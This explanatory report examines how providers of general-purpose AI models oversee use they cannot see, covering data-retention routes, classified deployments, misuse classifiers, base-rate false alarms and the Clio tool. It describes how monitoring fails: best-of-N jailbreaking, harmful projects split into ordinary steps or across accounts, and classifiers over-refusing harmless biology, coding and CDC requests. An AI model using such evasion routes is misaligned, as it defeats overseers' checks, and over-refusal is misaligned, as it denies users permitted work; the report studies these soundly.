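# Oversight of general-purpose AI models whose providers cannot see how they are used

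## Why does oversight depend on the context of use, and what changes with general-purpose models?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and standard-setters commonly want oversight to fit the context of use: who uses the system, for what purpose, in what setting, and with what consequences if it errs. This is hard with general-purpose AI models because the company that trains one sells or releases it for almost any use. Other organisations then use the model in hospitals, law firms and armies, and the company often cannot tell who they are or what they are doing with it.

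Article 3 of the EU AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Many researchers call such models foundation models; examples include GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Their breadth comes from their training. Developers of language models hide words in a huge body of text and train the model to fill the gaps, which gives it an internal representation of language that it can use for tasks it was not trained on (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). Under the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*).

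Several organisations usually stand between the training run and the person who reads the output. The provider develops the model, or pays someone else to, and makes it available under its own name. A downstream provider builds that model into a product or system. An integrator is a contractor that fits the model into a larger platform for a customer, often a government. The deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, uses the finished system in its own work. One firm can hold more than one of these roles, and the chain can be longer. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* maps a chain for openly released models in which Meta trains Llama, the makers of Meditron adapt it for medicine, sites such as Hugging Face host models for download, and application developers turn them into services for users who may be medical patients.

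### Why some errors need more checking than others

A program that marks suspected bleeding on head scans and a program that tidies up meeting notes might make mistakes equally often, but a missed haemorrhage can kill, while a mistake in the notes means somebody has to send a follow-up email. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the scan reader as a worked example. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system "for a specific task", and many people in its example hospital share that work. The radiologist can overrule the program on a single patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in accuracy across many patients, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for conditions where it performs badly.

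Meeting notes do not warrant that kind of review, because expert attention is scarce and reviewers introduce errors of their own. A deployer therefore has to decide who reviews the output and how expert they must be, what the system may do without permission, how much of its activity to log, and who has the power to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates only an illusion of control if it makes people responsible for an AI system without giving them the means to intervene.

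The idea that oversight should depend on context predates current models. The AI Principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already referred to safeguards "appropriate to the context", as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The clearest legal statement is Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and its requirements vary even among those. All of them need some means of human intervention, such as a stop button. For remote biometric identification (for example, picking a person out at a distance by face or gait), at least two competent people must also confirm a match before the deployer acts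 on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes a three-step procedure for choosing a form of oversight. The first step is to identify the scenario by its effect on human well-being, its safety implications and the regulations around it. The second is to assess the risk, and the third is to match the risk to a form of oversight. A person may approve each decision (human in the loop), supervise the system with the ability to intervene (on the loop), or decide whether and when to use the system at all (in command). The procedure is sensible, but it depends on someone being able to identify the scenario.

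### What a general-purpose model takes away

The provider of a single-purpose product can specify the context of use in advance. The AI Act calls the use the provider has in mind the intended purpose, "including the specific context and conditions of use". For the haemorrhage detector, this is easy to describe: head scans, in a hospital, with a radiologist present. Wang and colleagues note that the developer and deployer of such a tool often build it together, so both know the possible harms or could at least foresee them. Human review also works well for these tools. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) observe that the reviewer of a narrow tool receives a score with a known error rate and adds knowledge of the wider situation, which the tool lacks.

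Article 14(3) fits this arrangement closely. It allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. Both kinds depend on the provider knowing, before the sale, roughly where the system will be used.

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose of that kind. Wang and colleagues note that its builders need not know how or why others will adapt it. Relins and Birks add that creating a new application now takes no more than writing a prompt, so the list of uses can grow quickly. Lawyers disagree about whether such a model could still have an intended purpose in law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out two readings. Under one, a possible use is not an intended one, which would shift most of the burden to the deployer. Under the other, a provider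 that mentions a high-risk application in its acceptable-use policy (the terms on what users may and may not do) has made it an intended function. Settling the question would affect liability, but the provider still wouldn't know what a given customer is doing.

The provider of a general-purpose model can retrain it, alter its refusals or withdraw it, but may not know the context in which it is used. The deployer knows the context but cannot inspect or change the model's internals if it uses the model through an API (a connection over which its software sends requests to the provider's servers). It can still add filters, limit what the system can access, have a person review the output or decline to use the model. For this reason, Partnership on AI assigns safeguards for particular use cases to adapters and application developers. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone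 can download, the deployer can also change the model itself, but the provider then knows even less about how it is used.

The organisations between a model's provider and its users don't reliably make up for what the provider cannot see. Each can add its own standing instructions to the model, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only the instructions it wrote. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that firms also keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only from the combination of several firms' work and appear only in use. The paper would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This test is reasonable, but its criteria conflict for a general-purpose model, because the deployer has the knowledge and the provider has most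 of the control.

Even the deployer may not fully know how a model's output will be used. Relins and Birks describe a police force that uses a model to summarise incident reports, which seems like a low-stakes clerical job. The stakes rise when a supervisor uses one of the summaries to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety, even though the model and prompt are the same. A fluent summary is also harder to review than a score, because the supervisor would have to read the original report to find what was left out, and the summary was meant to save that time.

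Research on fairness has met the same obstacle. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, start from the seeming paradox that fairness requires an understanding of context, while general-purpose AI has no set context. Rather than prescribe fair outcomes in advance, they ask providers to disclose whom they supply and deployers to test the system where they use it. Safety engineers report a similar problem in fields such as clinical assistants and autonomous driving. According to *What's Your Context*, general-purpose components in these fields can exceed the limits of assurance methods that assume a bounded context.

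Nearly all oversight depends on the context of use, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their best example is a phishing email. The text is an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of deployment, and that blanket statements don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor exempt material such as sexual images of children, which is wrong however it is used. A provider can build in a refusal to produce such material without knowing anything about the customer, but most requests are more like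 the phishing email, where the harm depends on context.

### Two requests to rank vehicles

Suppose a relief agency and a military strike-planning cell each ask the same model to rank twelve vehicles by likely arrival time at a river crossing. Each pastes in a table of last known positions, speeds and road conditions. Neither has any reason to say why it wants the ranking, so the two prompts differ in little more than the map references.

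At the relief agency, the ranking settles which unloading crew starts first. If the model puts the fourth lorry second, some people stand about for an hour. A dispatcher can look over the list and phone a driver if something seems odd, and a simple record of predictions will do. The agency even gets a running measure of the model's accuracy for free, because the lorries turn up. (The stakes are not always this low: a lorry full of unrefrigerated insulin would justify a second look.)

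The strike cell uses the ranking to choose which vehicle to hit and when. An error can send a missile into the wrong truck, and this can't be corrected afterwards. Someone with the training and rank to refuse therefore has to check the target before the strike, using separate evidence to identify the vehicle. The model should not have permission to send its output directly to a weapon. The log should record the inputs, the model version and who approved the strike, and the people monitoring it need to be able to call it off until the last moment.

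Even a buyer who knows all this may not write it down. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the US Department of Defense's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting program. Wider policies set expectations about accountability and human involvement, but the purchasing rules require no dedicated document on human oversight and set no standard criterion for it. Because the paper analyzes policy texts rather than a weapon in service, it can show where oversight could be omitted but not that this has happened.

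The two customers look alike to the provider. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why, so a system that judges only the content will refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through. How strict oversight should be also depends on the user and the purpose. If the provider required a second approver for every ranking of vehicles, the dispatcher would soon switch to another model, but checks set to suit the dispatcher would be far too weak for the strike cell. The context can also change after the model has answered. If the relief agency sends its list to a military liaison officer so that the air force keeps clear of the convoy, a ranking made for unloading crews becomes an input to decisions about where to bomb.

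### Three kinds of blindness

The complaint that a provider "cannot see" how customers use its model can refer to quite different situations. In one, the data never reach the provider, because a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines or a copy of a model runs inside a sealed military network. AI Snake Oil counts the ability to monitor queries, and to find malicious use in them afterwards, as a notable advantage of models that stay on the provider's servers.

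In another case, the provider can see all the text but still cannot interpret it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives an example from computer security, a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to repair the code and a thief who has stolen it could both write that. The vehicle rankings are another example. Better access to the text would help the provider little in such cases, because the text does not show who is asking or what happens next.

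In other cases, the provider could see how its model is used but has agreed not to look. Under zero data retention, for instance, it does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. A hospital or law firm may want this to protect confidentiality. Automatic checks may still run while a request passes through, but the provider cannot study an account's history later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider studying that history the easier way to recognise misuse, since an analyst can weigh hundreds of queries together instead of judging each one alone.

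A technical connection could give a provider the data it lacks, and a new contract could let it inspect data it had promised not to look at. Neither would help a provider that cannot tell from a prompt whether the user is planning a convoy or compiling a target list. The strike cell may well combine all three obstacles, with a model on a closed network, terms that rule out inspection, and a prompt that would look like logistics to anyone who read it.

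## What can a provider see on each route by which a model reaches its users?

How much a provider can see depends mainly on whose computers run the model and what the contract lets the provider keep. The routes range from a chat app whose conversations the provider stores to a closed military network that sends nothing back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells through most of the routes in between and publishes data terms for them, so most of the examples here involve Claude, with OpenAI as the main comparison.

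A provider may "see" a prompt by running software that scores it as it passes through the provider's servers, by storing the text, or by having an employee read it. A provider that does one of these does not necessarily do the next. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default none of the company's staff can read the conversations it stores under that policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

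The table lists the routes roughly from most to least visible to the provider. The commercial rows are based mainly on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation. The Claude Gov row is based on *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a 27 August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The row above it is based on a company announcement, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Some entries, especially those on blocking, updating and ending access, are inferred from who runs the servers. "If told" means that the provider has to rely on what someone else tells it.

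| Route | Customer's identity | End user's identity | Prompts and outputs | Stated purpose | Block a request? | Update the model? | End access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Yes, from the account | Usually the account holder | Yes, and stores them | If told | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | Yes | If told | Yes; storage varies by provider, model and feature | If told | Yes | Yes | Yes |
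| API with zero data retention | Yes | If told | Software checks them in passing; storage only in exceptions | If told, but keeps no text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud resale, provider handles the data | Yes | If told | As on the API | If told | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud resale, cloud company handles the data | Depends on the cloud company | If told | Stored data stay with the cloud company | If told | Depends on the cloud company | By supplying a new version | Through the cloud company |
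| Integrator's platform | The integrator; its client if told | If told | Depends on who hosts the model | If told | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Depends on the host and the contracts |
| Classified cloud, as OpenAI describes it | Yes | Not stated | Its own classifiers check use | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, at least the classifiers | Can terminate the contract |
| Classified network, Claude Gov | The agency or its contractor | No | No | If told | No | Only by supplying a whole new model | Cannot shut down a deployed model |
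| Downloaded open weights | No | No | No | No | No | Can publish a new version, but users may ignore it | No |

### From the chat app to the integrator

A provider sees the most when people use its own app. Anthropic stores the inputs and outputs of people on its consumer plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's consumer plans have never had zero data retention. If the dispatcher at the relief agency pasted the table of vehicles into a chat app, the provider would have the account details, the table, the ranking and any earlier conversations it still stored.

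Through an API, the provider knows which organisation holds the account but usually not who typed the request. By default, OpenAI logs all API use to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers (software that scores text for signs of misuse). OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Except for its most capable models, Anthropic commits to keeping conversation content only where a feature cannot work without it. Such features include batch jobs, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days, and uploaded files, which it keeps until they expire or the customer deletes them. Anthropic may therefore hold the text of one request from a customer but not the next.

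Customers can also send profiles of their own end customers to Anthropic. The profiles contain no prompts or outputs, and Anthropic learns only what the customer chooses to send.

Resale through a cloud company complicates this, because products with similar names differ in who handles the data. If a hospital buys Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic is its data processor, the firm that handles the data on its behalf. The retention policy is then the same as on Anthropic's own API. If the hospital buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, another AWS product, the processor is Amazon. Google also sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and the company that manages each version is the data processor. An inspector would need to find out which product the hospital bought to know whether Anthropic could see its prompts.

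An integrator adds another contract between the provider and the user. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who studies procurement law, gives the example of Claude, which reached US classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the contractor Palantir. Tillipman points out that in such cases a separate commercial contract between the developer and the integrator, rather than the developer's agreement with the government, may govern how the military uses the model. If the integrator forwards requests to the provider's API, the provider still sees the text, though probably not the name of the officer who wrote it, but it sees no text if the integrator runs the model inside a closed network.

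### Zero data retention

Zero data retention leaves a provider with little more than automatic checks. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff cannot review prompts or responses, and its safety systems assess each exchange separately.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exceptions are broader. If its systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, so it can hold a series of results for an account without the text that produced most of them.

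Checking exchanges one at a time can miss a pattern that spans many of them. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to recognise from a single request. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the stored data stay in the cloud company's environment, not Anthropic's.

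The Stack wrote of enterprise customers "put off" by the rule. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks. Its solution is a system called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. Customers store the content themselves, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but receives the content only if the customer chooses to share it. The Next Web noted that the technical details were not public at the time of the announcement, so outsiders could not yet verify that the system keeps content from OpenAI's staff.

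Anthropic followed in September with a similar scheme, which is rolling out in phases to eligible customers, according to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. The activity data sit in the customer's cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer, that nobody at Anthropic reads them, and that the customer must find staff to handle them. This may suit a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it would do much less about a use that the bank's management had ordered, since the alert would go to the organisation responsible.

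### Claude Gov on classified networks

The best public evidence about a military network comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions on military use, and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Department argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, so the court had to consider what the company could technically do after delivery.

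The model at issue was Claude Gov, a line of models for national security users that the Department has used since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the technical facts as undisputed. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Department's prompts. Anthropic also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after deployment. Its usage policy for this work prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

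New versions give Anthropic little more information about how the Department uses Claude. A deployed Claude model does not change after delivery, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to change anything. Outside cloud companies and the Department then test the replacement before the Department uses it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

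If the strike cell that ranked vehicles at the river crossing used a model on these terms, Anthropic would not know that the cell existed. Only the Department or its contractors could check its strikes.

Much of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere. The evidence is still fairly strong, because the Department controls the systems and had a strong reason to contradict Ramasamy if he was wrong. Instead, the Department backed away from its own claim. On 17 March 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leadership was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might arrive with something harmful built in.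 The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

Anthropic keeps one kind of influence over such a network through the refusals it trained into the model. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld a separate exclusion of the company in September, relied partly on this influence, noting that restrictions built into Claude had stopped tasks for government users more than once. But the provider decides what the model should refuse before delivery, without knowing who will ask or why, and that decision can be wrong. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after learning of it. On a network whose prompts it cannot view, Anthropic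 would learn of a bad refusal only if somebody reported it.

### OpenAI's classified cloud

OpenAI has described an arrangement in which it would see far more. Its agreement with the Department, announced on 28 February 2026, covers only cloud deployment. OpenAI does not put models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It says it keeps full control over its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around the model, which include classifiers it runs and updates itself. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI maintains that these measures let it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

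The public can check only a small part of this. OpenAI has published some clauses of the contract, along with wording on domestic surveillance that it added on 2 March. Those clauses cover what the Department may do with the system. None mentions the classifiers, the cloud-only rule or the cleared staff, so the public has only the company's description of the parts that would give OpenAI its view of the network. Tillipman adds that OpenAI has not published the full text or identified the type of contract, so outsiders cannot judge whether the red lines are enforceable.

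OpenAI also does not explain what its classifiers look for on this network, who reads the results or what happens after an alert. The only response it names for a breach is terminating the contract. Some of the system may not have existed at the time. OpenAI wrote that its architecture "will enable" verification, and Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* cited a *New York Times* report that the company was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

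Tillipman nonetheless thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because software can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute comes afterwards. That seems right, provided the software can block requests and the Department lets it. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman considers it unresolved whether that permission or the safety stack would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use.

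The cloud-only rule does not prevent a model from being used for targeting. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, so a cloud service cannot power one. But the strike cell could send its table of vehicles to a cloud model and get a ranking back in seconds, with a person left to fire the missile. OpenAI's classifiers might well process that request, but they would still have to identify it as targeting.

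### Downloaded open weights

A provider that releases open weights has even less control over its model than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. In both cases, the provider cannot see how the model is used and cannot shut it down. But Anthropic knows which government department or contractor received its model, has a usage policy that its partners agreed to, and can decline to supply the next version. A provider of open weights has no list of recipients, and any recipient can train the model further to remove its refusals. If the provider later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but the old copies will still work.

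### Why customers want a provider that cannot see

Some of this loss of visibility is a by-product of engineering, but customers ask for much of it and providers sell it. Help Net Security describes zero data retention as the arrangement that most regulated buyers wanted. OpenAI lists financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research as the information those buyers are protecting. A drug company that asks a model about an unpatented compound does not want a copy of the question on another firm's servers, because even if that firm behaves well, the copy can leak or turn up in a lawsuit.

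A hospital covered by HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, does not automatically need a model provider that retains no data. Anthropic, for example, offers a separate arrangement for customers subject to HIPAA, under which it can retain data if it applies safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. A hospital may still prefer a provider that retains nothing, either because it has promised its patients more than the law requires or because data the provider does not keep cannot be stolen from it.

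Competition makes it harder for a provider to insist on keeping data. Anthropic introduced its retention rule in June 2026. By the end of September OpenAI had advertised a way to avoid such a rule, and Anthropic had begun to let eligible customers hold the data themselves. Both companies still run automated checks under the new schemes, but their own staff no longer read what the checks find.

Secrecy is only part of the reason a military customer may deny its supplier access. A supplier with access could leak details of an operation, and if it can stop misuse, it could also stop a legitimate mission. In his memorandum justifying the action against Anthropic, Michael warned that the model might contain hidden backdoors and that the company might disable it during combat. In the California case, the court treated Anthropic's lack of access as one of the facts that undermined the government's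 argument that the company was dangerous.

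## Can a provider infer the purpose of a request from its text?

A provider that can read a prompt can usually tell what it is about, but often cannot tell why the user wants the answer. Providers that can see their customers' conversations monitor them with classifiers that score each exchange, staff who review suspicious accounts, and software that groups large numbers of conversations by subject. All three methods work much better when the provider already knows something about the customer.

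### Misuse classifiers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company built a misuse classifier for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, to separate the biology content it wants to restrict from the content it wants to allow. It used these rules to develop training data for the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable 5 and the model's outputs. When the classifier flags either one, Claude Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology, answers the request instead.

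Making a classifier stricter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many that were very likely harmless, because it thought a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%. People who ask about lab results or symptoms should now get an answer from Fable 5 far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5 because Anthropic considers these subjects dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for good or harm.

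The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier fires. It does not show how many of the remaining alarms are mistakes, or how many harmful requests the narrower classifier now lets through. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

False alarms also occur outside biology. Anthropic acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards led it to refuse some of their test prompts or pass them to a weaker model.

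Users can help correct such errors only if they know that a safeguard has been triggered. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for how it had handled Fable 5's safeguards on the development of frontier language models, and decided to make them visible to users.

### Why most alarms can be false

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 breaks its rules. Its classifier catches 99% of the requests that break the rules and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The second column applies the same classifier to a small group of customers among whom 1 request in 100 breaks the rules.

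| Invented figures | All customers | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests that break the rules | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | 99 |
| False alarms | about 500,000 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.2% | 67% |

Across all customers, the classifier raises about 501,000 alarms to find 990 real cases. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 42,000 hours. In the high-risk group, two in three alarms are correct.

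The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. An alarm multiplies the odds that a request breaks the rules by 198, which is the 99% detection rate divided by the 0.5% false-alarm rate. For the general traffic, the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 505. In the high-risk group, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to 2 to 1. Knowing that a customer belongs to the high-risk group multiplies the starting odds by about 1,000, around five times as much as an alarm does. Without that knowledge, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.001% for half of its alarms to be correct.

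Real traffic probably has the same problem, though the public figures allow only a rough check. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose the true figure was 4% and that one session in 1,000 involved real misuse, which seems a high guess. At most one in 40 flagged sessions would then have involved misuse. That error rate is tolerable if the response is mild, such as switching to a weaker model, but not if the provider bans every flagged account.

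An identity check, a contract or a customer's history can give a provider information that is not in the text of a request. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, for example, Anthropic invites life scientists and security teams to apply for fuller capabilities through verification programmes. Such information can make a particular purpose more or less likely, but it does not establish the purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. Investigators found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

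### Reviewing whole accounts

A provider should learn more from several alarms on one account than from a single alarm. Suppose an account in the invented general traffic sends three requests for the same purpose, and the classifier flags all three. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance that the account was breaking the rules would rise from 0.2% after the first alarm to 28% after the second and almost 99% after the third.

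Mistakes are rarely independent, however. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. They also flagged requests for advice on CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. Someone who runs a fantasy game every week would set off the same false alarm every week, and a system that counted alarms would rate the account as more suspicious each time. A human reviewer who opened the account would quickly see that the requests were about a game.

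Human reviewers can also use facts that a classifier was not built to weigh. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on a virus, along with every related exchange. Staff still investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, although the topic alone might have suggested vaccine research.

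Reviewing a whole account can still fail to reveal the purpose of a request, since one person or team can use several accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group that was developing software for armed drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened one of them would have had no reason to worry based on that account alone.

### Clio and its successors

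Tamkin and colleagues found the errors about games and CVs with Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the raw conversations. Clio works in stages:

1. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
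3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones, which analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. They tested it on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics, and it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no clusters with private data.

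The accuracy test was about topics, and knowing a request's topic doesn't always reveal its purpose. One of the clusters that Clio found in real traffic concerned transport systems, traffic flow and route planning. The relief agency's and the strike cell's requests to rank vehicles by arrival time would both fit there, so Clio would still group them together even if it never got a topic wrong. Tamkin and colleagues list among Clio's fundamental limits that it cannot definitively determine what a user intends and that it has no information about what people do after the conversations it analyses.

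Clio is more useful for finding coordination. In one case it grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster. For safety work, it turns off Clio's minimum cluster size and final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This makes Clio less private when used for safety than when used to produce public statistics.

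The safety runs cover consumer accounts and part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, but even they exclude some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Later work has mostly tested Clio's usefulness for research or tried to strengthen its privacy. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match Claude conversations to a standard list of work tasks. It then repeated the analysis with clusters instead of individual conversations and found similar results for many questions, such as which occupations use AI most. This supports using clusters to describe a large population, which is much easier than identifying one customer who is misusing the model.

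Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that they can leak information about a user's conversation. *Urania* (2025) adds a guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing any one conversation can change the results. It describes clusters only with keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's formal analysis covers one conversation at a time. A person with many conversations can affect the results at several stages, and Urania leaves protecting such users to future work.

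These guarantees suit a provider that wants to publish what its customers do in general. They are of little use for finding a lone misuser, because a system that hides the effect of any single conversation also hides a dangerous one. Clio lacks the formal guarantee but has a similar weakness. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for rare behaviour, "such as a single example of extreme misuse".

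### Harmful projects made of ordinary steps

Better classifiers would reduce errors only on requests whose text contains a clue to their purpose, and a harmful project can consist of steps that are each ordinary. Anthropic's investigators found this with a buyer who was probably obtaining goods for Russian government and defence customers. The buyer's requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". A classifier strict enough to block them would also block routine requests from any hospital's purchasing department.

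Many steps in biological research can serve harmful and beneficial projects equally well. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic describes two projects on venoms and toxins that its biology classifier left largely unimpeded, which it says was by design. The company built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both permit the benefits and prevent the harm in such technical fields, because classifiers cannot reliably identify the user's intent. It now argues that the only safe course is to offer the most advanced biological capabilities to vetted users.

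Sometimes the user does not know the purpose either. Anthropic's report gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a provider had asked one of them what a request was for, the researcher would have given an honest but mistaken answer.

Looking at a project as a whole can reveal warning signs that its individual parts lack, so providers have good reason to review accounts and groups of related accounts. But each provider sees only the parts that pass through its own models. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio could miss harm that becomes apparent only across requests to different models.

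### The refused prompts at the CDC

A provider can also make the opposite error and refuse a customer who has a good reason to ask. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into refusals when using Claude in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed them to the agency's use of the general commercial version instead of one tailored to government work. In its account of the incident, the court did not quote the prompts or say whether the model itself or a separate safeguard refused them.

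Anthropic's solution was to enable use "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", which depended on knowing who the customer was. Very few requests from a public health agency are likely to serve a harmful purpose, so nearly all of the hypothetical classifier's alarms would be false.

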